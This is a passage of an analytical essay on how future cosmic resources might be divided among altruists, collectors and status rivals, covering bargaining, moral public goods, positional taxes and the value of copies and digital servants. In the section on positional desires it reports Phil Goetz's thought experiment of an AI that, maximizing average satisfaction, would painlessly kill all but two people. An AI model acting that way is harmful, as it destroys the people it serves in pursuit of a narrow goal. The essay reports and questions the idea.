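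Since trade adds so little between linear groups, the share of resources that altruists hold before trading matters a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population, or 10 in N instead of 1 in N. They reasoned that the people who now care about what happens on a cosmic scale are mostly altruists, but that wealth and reflection may give many other people open-ended wants too.

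If satiable people sold their galaxies to everyone with linear preferences on equal terms, altruists who made up 1% of the population would end up with about 10% of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, or 2 billion. If they were one in a million, the lowest figure MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, they would get about 200,000. Both results assume that trade multiplies the altruists' share by ten, which is only a guess. The altruists would also have to agree on what is good, or they would be several linear groups with little to offer one another.

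### Bargaining before people are rich

The same two people can reach very different bargains depending on when they negotiate. Suppose someone with today's standard of living negotiates with an altruist over all the reachable galaxies, and neither can use any of them without a deal. This person's satisfaction grows logarithmically with their standard of living, so becoming a million times richer would add 13.8 units, and would take much less than one star's resources. Owning every galaxy as well would add 1 more. The altruist cares only about the galaxies and would get 1 unit from having all of them.

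In a Nash bargain, the two sides maximize the product of their gains, which is (13.8 + s)(1 − s), where s is the first person's share of the galaxies. This is largest when s is zero, so the altruist gets every galaxy and the first person gets 13.8 of a possible 14.8 units. If they wait to bargain until the first person is already a million times richer, those 13.8 units no longer count as a gain from the deal. The product becomes s(1 − s), and each gets half the galaxies.

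MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with quasilinear utility are easy to satisfy while they still lack things that matter much more to them than galaxies. But an early bargain with such a person works only if they would otherwise stay poor. Someone who expects technology to make them rich anyway has no reason to give up galaxies for comforts.

Another reason to bargain early is that nobody yet knows what they will want after long reflection. A person who might turn out to be an altruist, a collector or neither has some reason to accept rules that are fair to all three. Once they know, they will prefer rules that favour themselves.

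Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. A collector who wanted more galaxies could threaten an altruist in the same way, and the altruist would probably be less willing to threaten anything terrible in return. If people carried out even a small fraction of such threats, the harm could offset much of the good that trade does, especially on moral views that weigh suffering more heavily than happiness.

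### Paying together for something everyone values a little

A different kind of agreement, to fund moral public goods, could achieve much more than a doubling. Moral public goods are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, and each of those people benefits no matter who pays. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might be willing to help relieve poverty only if everyone else did too.

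Paul Christiano introduced the term in *Moral public goods*, with the example of a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Suppose each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant, so a coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together, and therefore a million times less about any one of them. Giving away a coin is then worth only a hundredth of a coin to him, so he won't do it voluntarily. But if a tax takes one coin from every noble, the peasants get a thousand coins, which is worth ten coins to each noble, so every noble will want the tax.

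Forethought's own example uses much richer people, who have open-ended personal wants. Ten billion people have $10,000 each, and each person's satisfaction is

U = √x + 0.025y + (5×10⁻¹²)g,

where x is the dollars they spend on basics, y the dollars they spend on copies of themselves, and g the dollars that everyone together spends on a good they all value. By the equal-margins rule, someone acting alone spends $400 on basics, $9,600 on copies and nothing on the shared good.

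If an agreement binds everybody to spend the same amounts, the shared good receives 10 billion dollars for each dollar a person gives. That is worth 10¹⁰ × 5×10⁻¹², or 0.05 units of satisfaction, to each person. This is twice the value of a dollar spent on copies, so nobody buys copies any more. The marginal utility of basics, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05 at $100, so each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good. Each person's satisfaction rises from 260 units to 505, and 99% of all resources go to a good that nobody would have paid for alone.

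If one person with the same preferences owned the whole $100 trillion, they would spend nothing on the shared good, because there would be nobody else to contribute under an agreement. A dollar spent on copies gives each person five billion times as much satisfaction as a dollar spent on the shared good, so an agreement works only if at least five billion people join. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value their own projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be as high as a few billion. At a ratio of a thousand, an agreement would break even with a thousand owners. With a million owners, each would get a thousand times as much value from it as from acting alone.

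Ordinary trade can therefore undermine this kind of agreement. Suppose 99% of these people have modest wants and sell everything beyond their basic needs to the other 1%. If each of the 100 million buyers gave a dollar to the shared good, each would gain only 0.0005, so they would keep buying copies instead. The sellers might still vote for a tax to fund the shared good, but it would make the buyers worse off.

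### Why people might not pay their share

In Forethought's example, someone who breaks the agreement while everyone else keeps it can go back to buying copies and still benefit from nearly $99 trillion of the shared good. This free-riding gives them 755 units of satisfaction, compared with 505 for keeping the agreement. Everyone has the same incentive to free-ride, and if they all do, each is back at 260 units.

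An assurance contract is meant to prevent free-riding by taking effect only if enough people sign. If it requires every signature, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can stop the project. If it requires only 90% of people to sign, a person gains from signing only when their signature brings the total to 90%.

Forethought models a contract of this kind for 1,000 people who each value a dollar of the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. Each signer pays $1 if at least 900 sign. A person whose signature is decisive gains $8, because they pay $1 for $900 of the shared good, which is worth $9 to them. If the contract would succeed without them, signing costs them $1. If everyone signs with the same probability, the only equilibrium in which anyone signs has a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds only a third of the time.

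Larger groups do better if the gains are enormous. If 100 million people value a dollar spent on the shared good 0.1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it only 0.001% as much, the chance of success is 0.001%, although each signer would get a benefit worth $900 for every $1 contributed.

Paying signers a small reward if the contract fails changes little, because the main temptation not to sign is the hope that it will succeed anyway. Saijo and Yamato (2010) proved that some kinds of one-off voluntary scheme can never guarantee that everyone contributes to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Forethought thinks that schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has paid so far, might work better, but has studied them less.

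People who can edit their own minds could free-ride in a new way. Someone who expects to be asked to share the cost of a good could stop caring about it beforehand, so that nobody asks them to pay. Their earlier self would get what it wanted without paying, but if everyone did this, no one would be left to pay. An organiser could commit in advance to asking everyone who had ever cared about the good to contribute, but people might then rush to edit their minds before the organiser made that commitment.

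Social pressure can work in a small community, but Forethought doubts that it works beyond hundreds or thousands of people. It prefers a government that can tax, in a world where many people share power. But governments can tax people for things they don't value. The goods that win support also may not be the ones with the widest appeal. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as something all humanity wants. If a tenth of 10 billion people belong to the same nation and share this view, each gets ten times as much from an agreement with each other as from one with all humanity. Such an agreement could replace a billion private monuments with one national monument of the same total size.

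### When agreement makes no difference

The result depends on how people's wants weaken as they are satisfied. The table shows the share of all resources that goes to the shared good under four kinds of preference. The first row is Forethought's example, and the others assume either 100 people with 10 units of wealth each or one owner with all 1,000.

| Preferences | One owner | Many separate owners | Many owners bound together |
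|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended wish for copies, much weaker wish for the shared good | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Square-root satisfaction from personal spending and from the shared good | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| Personal wants that stop at 1 unit, very weak linear wish for the shared good | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| A fixed 5% to the shared good | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, spreading wealth among people who can't coordinate cuts funding for the shared good from half of all resources to a hundredth, partly because each person can rely on the others' gifts. In the third row, everybody meets their personal wants first, with or without an agreement. A single owner leaves slightly more for the shared good because only one person's wants must be met.

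The last row is the most worrying, because it resembles how people give today. An agreement works by making the shared good cheaper for each person, but people who always give 5% would give the same amount anyway. An agreement would also be impossible if people had no moral aims in common, and unnecessary if they already cared about little else.

Agreements might not require contact between the parties. Under a theory called evidential cooperation in large worlds, someone who decides to pay for a shared good gets evidence that similar decision-makers elsewhere, perhaps in regions they can never reach, will do the same. Forethought argues that this could make the effective price of shared goods very low, even for a single owner of everything. It also argues that this removes the temptation to free-ride, because deciding to cheat would be evidence that the others cheat too. *Universes can specialize*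 makes a related case for trade with other universes and describes the possible gains for someone with linear preferences as astronomical. But this works only for people who accept the unusual decision theory and believe that enough distant agents think like them and share some of their values. Forethought's researchers disagree among themselves about how large the effect would be.

### A truce between rivals

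Rivals can gain from an agreement even if they have no moral aims. In the gap model, two rivals who each have 1,000 in wealth both spend 990 on display and end up level. If both agree to spend nothing on display, the gap between them stays the same and 99% of their resources become free for other uses. Each rival's satisfaction rises from 2.3 to 6.9.

What they do with the freed resources depends on their other wants. If two rivals with a billion units each also have a weak wish to give that never fades, they would go from spending almost everything on display to giving almost everything away. The abundance argument works for people like this, but only once they end their rivalry.

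But each person has a strong reason to cheat. With 1,000 units for ordinary consumption, giving up one unit lowers a person's satisfaction by about a thousandth of a unit. Spending that unit on display while the other person spends nothing raises it by about a tenth, or 100 times as much. The best way to cheat is to spend about 46 units on display, which raises satisfaction by 0.9. The other person then has good reason to respond, and the contest starts again.

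Two rivals who can watch each other may be able to keep a truce without outside help. Suppose they get 1,000 new units every year. If one of them cheats, the cheater gains 0.9 for a year, but if the truce then collapses for good, both lose 4.6 in every later year. Tomasik notes that repeated encounters are a strong basis for cooperation, as Robert Axelrod found in his computer tournaments. A truce is harder to keep among millions of people. The economist Robert Frank writes in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that private agreements about positional spending are often impractical.

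Rivals with unequal wealth may disagree about the terms. Hopkins finds that when people care about the size of the gap, the spending pattern that maximizes total satisfaction can leave the rich worse off than open competition does. In the gap model, someone with 2,000 whose rival has 1,000 gets 7.9 units from staying ahead and 7.6 if nobody displays anything, so they would refuse a total ban. But they would accept a deal in which both cut their display by the same amount, since that would preserve their lead and leave them with about twice as much for everything else.

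### Taxing display

Frank has argued for decades that governments should do what rivals cannot arrange for themselves. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he compares taxes on positional spending to pollution fees. He asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most choose the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks' holiday where others have six and two weeks where others have one, most choose the longer holiday. Frank concludes that people competing over houses end up with too much house and too little free time. If they cared equally about rank in both, he argues, there would be no arms race, because falling behind in one would hurt as much as getting ahead in the other would help.

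In *Paying for Expanded Care Provision* (2025), Frank proposes a steeply progressive tax on what each family spends. A family would report its income, then subtract what it had saved and a generous standard deduction. Tax rates would start low and rise with the remainder. He claims the rich would hardly notice, because what they still want is mostly in short supply and goes to the highest bidder. If all the bidders for a penthouse overlooking Central Park have less money, the same person still gets it.

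The claim is exactly right for equal rivals in the gap model. If a tax on all spending takes half of each rival's 1,000 units, each still keeps 10 for ordinary consumption and cuts display from 990 to 490. Neither is less satisfied, and the government collects 500 units from each. But if the rivals care about the ratio between their displays and devote 20% of their wealth to display, the same tax cuts their ordinary consumption from 800 units to 400, which is a real loss. Frank believes that people in rich countries long ago passed the point where more private consumption for everyone makes them healthier or happier. Even if he is right about bigger mansions and costlier weddings, he may be wrong about products nobody has invented yet.

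A tax on display alone would do more for the rivals. If the government takes nine units for every unit spent on display, each rival in the gap model keeps 100 units for ordinary consumption, spends 90 on display and pays 810 in tax. Their satisfaction doubles to 4.6 even if they get nothing from the revenue. The government should not return the revenue to them in equal shares, because each would then spend 900 units on display. Removing display entirely would take a tax of 99 units per unit of display, and the rate would have to rise as the rivals got richer.

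Governments would struggle to decide what to tax. Frank says in Cornell Alumni Magazine that the ideal tax on each good would match the harm it does to others, but that nobody has the information to set it. He thinks a progressive tax on total spending would work almost as well. Taxes on particular luxuries tend to do badly. If a government taxed giant sculptures, for example, people might build giant fountains instead. Houston, in a review of Frank's book *Luxury Fever*, mentions a tax on luxury boats that the United States later repealed.

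*Against Makeup?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that Frank has no evidence that the activities he wants to tax cause more wasteful status-seeking than the ones he wants to subsidise. *Assume the Positional*, a comment on Frank's work, accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that other mechanisms already limit the waste, so Frank overstates the case for government action. Both question whether governments would intervene in the right places, but neither disputes that rivals would gain from agreeing to stop competing.

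Frank's tax has a more serious weakness when the contest is over ownership, because it exempts savings. Frank counts it as an advantage that people would save more. The tax would discourage two rivals from using up stars to build monuments, but not from competing to own more stars. It could even lead them to hoard stars instead of building. Stopping a contest over ownership would take a tax on wealth. *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2023) works out which taxes are best when people compare both their consumption and their wealth with those of others, including people abroad.

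### Caps and ranks

A cap is simpler than a tax. If nobody may spend more than 50 units on display, two equal rivals will each spend 50, stay level, and have 950 left for other things. The exact limit hardly matters, as long as it is low and applies to everyone.

Governments could also limit the number of ranks that people can buy. Xiao studies a seller who offers different levels of a positional good, such as priority boarding or credit cards in several colours. If the seller serves everyone, allowing only one level makes buyers better off on average when few of them value status far more than the rest. But if even a small group values it enormously, a single level can make buyers worse off on average, because that group loses more than the others save.

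In Xiao's best scheme for buyers, everyone pays what they bid, higher bidders rank higher, and the seller shares all the revenue equally among the buyers. Two rivals could bid stars for a title in this way without destroying any, though they would have to care about the title itself rather than who had more stars after the refund.

### Keeping an agreement across galaxies

Distance makes all such agreements hard to police. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Representatives from its edge would need 55 million years to arrive, even if they travelled as digital signals, and their decisions would take another 55 million years to get home. Inspectors could make the return trip too, but dishonest inhabitants of a galaxy might destroy them, and this would be hard to prove.

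Tomasik concludes that the easiest time to divide the cosmos is before the first probes leave. Each group could get its own region, or all the probes could carry the same instructions to carry out a compromise. The second plan removes the temptation to seize more than one's share, because whichever probe arrives first would carry out the same compromise. Each galaxy could also contain members of every group to watch one another. But any such plan depends on machines that keep the same goals for billions of years, which Tomasik thinks would be very hard to build.

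A truce over displays of wealth would be easier to enforce than arms control in one respect, because cheating to gain status can't stay secret. A hidden weapon can still win a war, but a monument raises its owner's standing only if rivals know about it, and then they can respond. Building one in a distant galaxy would bring no admiration on Earth for millions of years, so it would tempt only people who were content to know privately that they had more than everyone else.

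### Why a collector would not sign

Suppose a collector's satisfaction is ln(x) + z/10, where x is ordinary consumption and z is spending on galaxies. With a wealth of 1,000, the collector spends 10 on ordinary consumption and 990 on galaxies. Each rival also spends 990, but on display.

An agreement to stop would help the rivals and hurt the collectors. The rivals would go from 2.3 units of satisfaction to 6.9, because each would lose only a display that the other's display was cancelling out. The collectors would go from 101.3 units to 6.9, because neither gains anything when the other owns fewer galaxies. A tax on all spending that took half their wealth would leave the rivals' satisfaction unchanged but cut each collector's to 51.3. The government could still impose the tax to benefit other people, but it would be taking something the collectors valued.

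Offering a truce could therefore help show which kind of desire someone has. A rival has good reason to accept if they trust the others to keep to it. A collector will refuse, or demand something in return that they value at least as much as the galaxies.

In Forethought's example, people who want unlimited copies of themselves give them up for a shared good when enough others do the same. Collectors might accept a similar trade. This could work if there were billions of them, all caring slightly about the same moral aim and living under a government that could make them contribute. A lone collector who owned most of the galaxies would have no rival to make peace with and too few partners to contribute to any joint project. Altruists would then have to find a use for the galaxies that the collector didn't mind, or offer something the collector wanted more.

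## How much would be lost if resources went to such desires

If altruists cannot win the collectors over, the loss depends on what the collectors do with their galaxies and on what makes a future good. An owner could satisfy personal desires by filling a galaxy with empty shrines or with happy copies of themselves. On some moral views, the copies would be worth almost as much as anything an altruist could build, while the shrines would be worth nothing.

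### Four uses of one galaxy

Suppose a galaxy's owner can leave it untouched or fill it with monuments, happy copies of themselves, or flourishing people of many kinds. By Ord's estimate, an average reachable galaxy gives off about 2×10³⁶ watts of starlight. Even if each inhabitant used a million times as much power as the average person today, the galaxy could support roughly 10²⁷ people at once.

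Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. An untouched galaxy or a galaxy of monuments adds only its owner's pleasure, which is trivial beside 10²⁷ good lives. But the copies' wellbeing counts as much as anyone else's. If their lives are slightly better than the average life in the mixed population and need no more resources to support, a total utilitarian should prefer the copies.

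Other people think a good future needs only limited resources. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all very happy and free to live almost as they like, with minimal suffering among animals and artificial minds. In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill give this future 80% of the value of the best achievable one on views that put a low enough ceiling on value. On linear views, even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the best future's value. Someone who thinks limited resources are enough should care little about what happens to a distant galaxy once the utopia near home is secure.

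However, they should care a great deal if the galaxy might contain suffering. Some limited views add up good and bad separately, with a ceiling on how much the good can count, and on these views an untouched galaxy is safer than an inhabited one. Suppose the good around one star is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and the same amount of bad subtracts as much value as that good adds. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars then loses at least half of all achievable value if the people around one of them are miserable.

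If satisfying preferences is what matters, the best use of the galaxy depends on whose preferences count. If only existing people count, the best use is mostly whatever the owner wants, though strangers' wishes matter too. Some environmentalists, for example, might want most of the cosmos to remain a nature preserve. If people the owner could create also count, an inhabited galaxy is much better, because 10²⁷ people have far more wants to satisfy than one owner does. As Matthew Barnett (2024) explains in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, preference utilitarians count any being that has preferences, which could include AI systems.

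| Use of the galaxy | Total utilitarianism | Limited view, with a utopia near home secure | Preferences of existing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Almost nothing | Adds little, with no risk of suffering | Best if the owner is a collector |
| Monuments | Almost nothing | Adds little | Best if the owner wants monuments |
| Happy copies of the owner | Enormous | Adds little | Best if the owner wants copies |
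| Flourishing people of many kinds | Enormous | Adds little | Best if the owner is an altruist |

In an earlier example, patient altruists ended up with a third of all resources and patient collectors with two thirds. If the altruists use their share as well as possible and the collectors leave theirs untouched, a total utilitarian would say humanity has lost two thirds of what it could have achieved. If the collectors instead make copies whose lives are half as good as those the altruists create, the loss falls to one third. Someone who holds the limited view would see almost no loss in either case, provided nobody suffers.

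The owner's copies may be less than half as good as the altruists' people. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to produce far more value than nearly all others, partly because the best possible experiences may be far better than any a human brain can have. If the copies were only a hundredth as good, they would reduce the total utilitarian's loss from 66.7% to 66%.

### What copies lack

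Many people would prefer the mixed population to the copies, even if the copies were slightly happier. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill argues that variety is valuable in itself and proposes a theory in which similar experiences add less and less value.

He illustrates it with nine kinds of experience on a three-by-three grid. Each experience of the eight outer kinds spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and the neighbouring cells. A cell that receives x units has a value of x/(x + 1), which never reaches 1. Suppose a population has 54 units of wellbeing. If everyone has the same kind of experience, from the middle of one side, six cells receive 9 units each and the total value is 5.4. Spreading the same wellbeing evenly over the eight outer kinds gives a total of about 7.6. However many copies of that one experience the owner makes, their total value stays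 below 6, while the value of a varied population can approach 9.

In the full theory, each experience affects only a tiny part of a much larger range of possibilities, so a galaxy of copies would fall much further short. MacAskill presents the theory as a draft, and people who think each happy life matters equally will reject it.

On MacAskill's theory, near-duplicates add less value, as exact duplicates do, so an owner could not avoid the problem by giving each copy a slightly different life. The copies would have to become very different from one another, and the owner might then no longer think of them as copies. Slight differences would be enough if the theory only treated identical experiences as a single experience, an idea that *The Saturation View some responses* also discusses.

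### When one person's success is another's failure

Positional desires are a problem for anyone who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible, because extra resources can change whose desires are satisfied but not how many people's are. If two collectors each want ten galaxies, twenty galaxies will satisfy both. But if Ada and Ben each want to own more galaxies than the other, at most one of them can succeed, whether they have twenty galaxies between them or twenty billion.

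If a thousand people each want to be the richest in their group, at least 999 will fail. If they only want to be richer than the typical member, about half can succeed, but giving everyone a galaxy won't raise that number. Someone who counts satisfied preferences therefore has no reason to spend resources on such a contest, except for the enjoyment people get from taking part or the things they build.

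Phil Goetz used this problem to argue that an AI might be unable to give everyone what they want. He had been reading celebrity memoirs and noticed that the people in them wanted to own the longest yacht, whatever its length.

Goetz imagined two AI systems that must give people what they value without changing their values. One serves people who want things for their own properties, which is difficult but may be possible. The other serves people who want to rank above others, and it cannot succeed because raising one person's status lowers somebody else's. He considered a few tricks, such as sending people on journeys near the speed of light so that their periods of high status seem longer than their periods of low status. He suggested that the best plan for an AI that maximized only average satisfaction would probably be to painlessly kill everyone except one man and one woman, each of whom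 would then rank first among their own sex.

He also rejected giving everyone the feeling of high status while nobody ranks low. Not everyone can outrank others, and in his view, a desire that everyone could satisfy would be a different desire. The AI therefore cannot satisfy everyone, but how much this matters depends largely on how much people mind losing.

One reply to Goetz was that even the losers of a status contest might greatly prefer a future with an AI that helps everyone, since it could improve people's health, lifespan and understanding without changing their ranks. A commenter argued that a middle-class person today probably lives far better than a king in 4000 BC. Goetz disagreed about people who care a lot about status. He guessed that 75% of people would say they would rather have been the king, though he was very unsure of the number. The reply works for anyone who wants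 rank as one thing among many, but not for the few who would give up nearly everything else to rule.

Another commenter suggested giving people status in separate fields, so that one could be a leading pianist and another a leading chef. That would help people who mainly care about their own field, but fame tends to spread beyond the field where someone earned it. Others thought that people could persuade one another to enjoy pursuits that let everyone gain, even if an AI should not change their values for them. Another objection was that people don't usually insist on the best. For example, they look for the best partner they think they can get, and they may be content with a respectable rank.

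These replies make the problem look much less serious for most people, but they do not refute Goetz's point about those who insist on coming first. An AI in charge of all resources could give such people very little, since giving them more would not increase the number of winners, and use the galaxies for desires that resources can satisfy. But if the rivals owned the galaxies themselves, no one else would decide how to use them.

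### How much people would spend on themselves

Barnett and the computer engineer Wei Dai disagreed about how much of the cosmos would go to personal desires. Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, argued that if AI systems reliably do what people want, people will mostly use them to increase their own consumption. He cited data showing that American households put only 3.1% of their 2019 spending toward gifts and charity. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, yet they still mostly look after themselves, their families and their friends. He expected future settlers to send probes to other galaxies for a return on their investment, not out of a duty to fill the universe with happy beings.

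Dai asked what selfish consumption would look like once people had developed every useful technology, say a million years from now. He expected people to satisfy their selfish desires fairly easily, leaving most resources to moral aims that can use any amount, though he admitted he might be failing to imagine other uses. He argued that economic forces favour those who are good at gathering resources, but may leave them free to decide how to use those resources once the competition ends. He was more worried that people would make moral mistakes, or would use up the resources in wars, races and extravagant displays.

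Barnett replied that it was very unclear whether anyone could satisfy selfish desires completely. He said that growth so far had not obviously led people to give away a larger share of their income. He also thought wasteful competition was unlikely to use up nearly everything, because past competition had often led to inventions that increased total consumption.

Barnett has better evidence about the present, but it comes from people whose extra money still buys things they badly want, while Dai is asking about people who already have all those things. Dai's prediction still depends on personal desires fading faster than moral ones. His doubt about his own imagination is also fair, since he might be overlooking people who would want to collect galaxies.

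Giving 3.1% of the reachable galaxies to altruistic ends would set aside about 620 million of them. Someone who thinks a good future needs only limited resources would find that more than enough. A total utilitarian would still regret losing the other 97%, unless selfish people happened to fill those galaxies with good lives.

### What self-interest could still achieve

Self-interest has produced a lot of good before. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that few people have tried to make the whole world rich, yet humanity is far richer than it was a few centuries ago. Adam Smith explained that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and baker's concern for their own interest. If future people understand what is good for them and trade freely, they might improve one another's lives in the same way.

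Status is an exception to this pattern, as a post at Econlib (2005) notes. It also mentions a reply from the economist Tyler Cowen, who cited Thomas More's argument that people's need for approval is useful to society. People who compete for approval may do useful things, but only if the people they want to impress value those things.

Happiness also counts the same whatever the motive behind it. In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argued that an AI that makes itself extremely happy for selfish reasons does as much good as one that creates another happy AI. A critic replied that selfish people would create far fewer beings, so their happiness might be negligible compared with what people could achieve by deliberately creating good lives.

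The critic's point is very strong if each owner wants only one life, since an equal share of the reachable starlight could keep about 5×10³⁴ bodies alive. It is much weaker if owners want trillions of happy copies, or if one mind can become vastly happier by using more resources. The critic also thought status seekers might compete for land on Earth or the most attractive stars, which would let people with other aims buy most of the computing power cheaply.

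MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people pursuing their own interests would reach the best outcomes, even if everyone understood what was good for them. People could improve their own lives without creating enough new good lives. The best experiences might be so alien that nobody alive could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat would have to stop being a bat to know what human life is like. Anyone who created minds capable of such experiences would be doing it for someone else. Some things, such as untouched nature, may also be valuable without being good for anyone.

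MacAskill and Moorhouse do describe a view on which self-interest might be enough. If wellbeing is all that matters, and people can tell directly how good an experience is by having it, everyone might end up seeking the same excellent experiences. They see some merit in this view but advise against being confident in it. People may also refuse what is best for them, for instance by choosing not to become machines for generating bliss, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that this could be reasonable.

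*No Easy Eutopia* suggests that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. Suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on each of happiness, freedom, variety and fairness, but only 0.1 on its treatment of artificial minds. Its average score is 0.74, but the product is less than 0.07. A selfish civilisation could therefore be far better than the world today and still miss nearly all the value it could have achieved.

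### Beings made to serve their owners

Untouched galaxies and empty monuments harm nobody directly, but a monument might need builders, and a rich owner might want attendants, admirers or opponents to defeat, who could be harmed. In reply to Goetz, one commenter suggested creating "fake people" to fill the low ranks, so that every real person could have a high one. If the fake people could feel anything, this would only move the problem to them.

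Owners might treat conscious digital servants as they now treat software. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that such beings could suffer, or could have lives much worse than they might have had. If death is bad for them, switching each one off at the end of a task would cause harm on an enormous scale. Owning them might also be wrong even if they enjoyed their work.

A total utilitarian would see little difference between a galaxy of monuments and an untouched one, but using servants to build the monuments would make the difference large. If 10²⁷ builders had lives even slightly worse than not existing, the monuments would be far worse than leaving the galaxy alone. A view that counts satisfied preferences could reach the opposite conclusion, because the owner could design servants who wanted only to serve. They would all get what they wanted, so the galaxy would score extremely well. Many people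 would take this as a reason to doubt that satisfied preferences are all that matters.

Much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chickens can't do this, and that people could design digital minds never to complain. Barnett notes that most people still eat meat, although many of them dislike causing animals to suffer. He thinks it at least somewhat likely that the capacity to suffer will make AI systems more productive or cheaper to train, in which case owners would have to give something up to prevent suffering.

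If good treatment is cheap, people who care about the servants could pay the owners to provide it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that even a minority could greatly improve digital beings' lives this way. But if suffering makes servants more useful, preventing it will cost more with every servant an owner creates.
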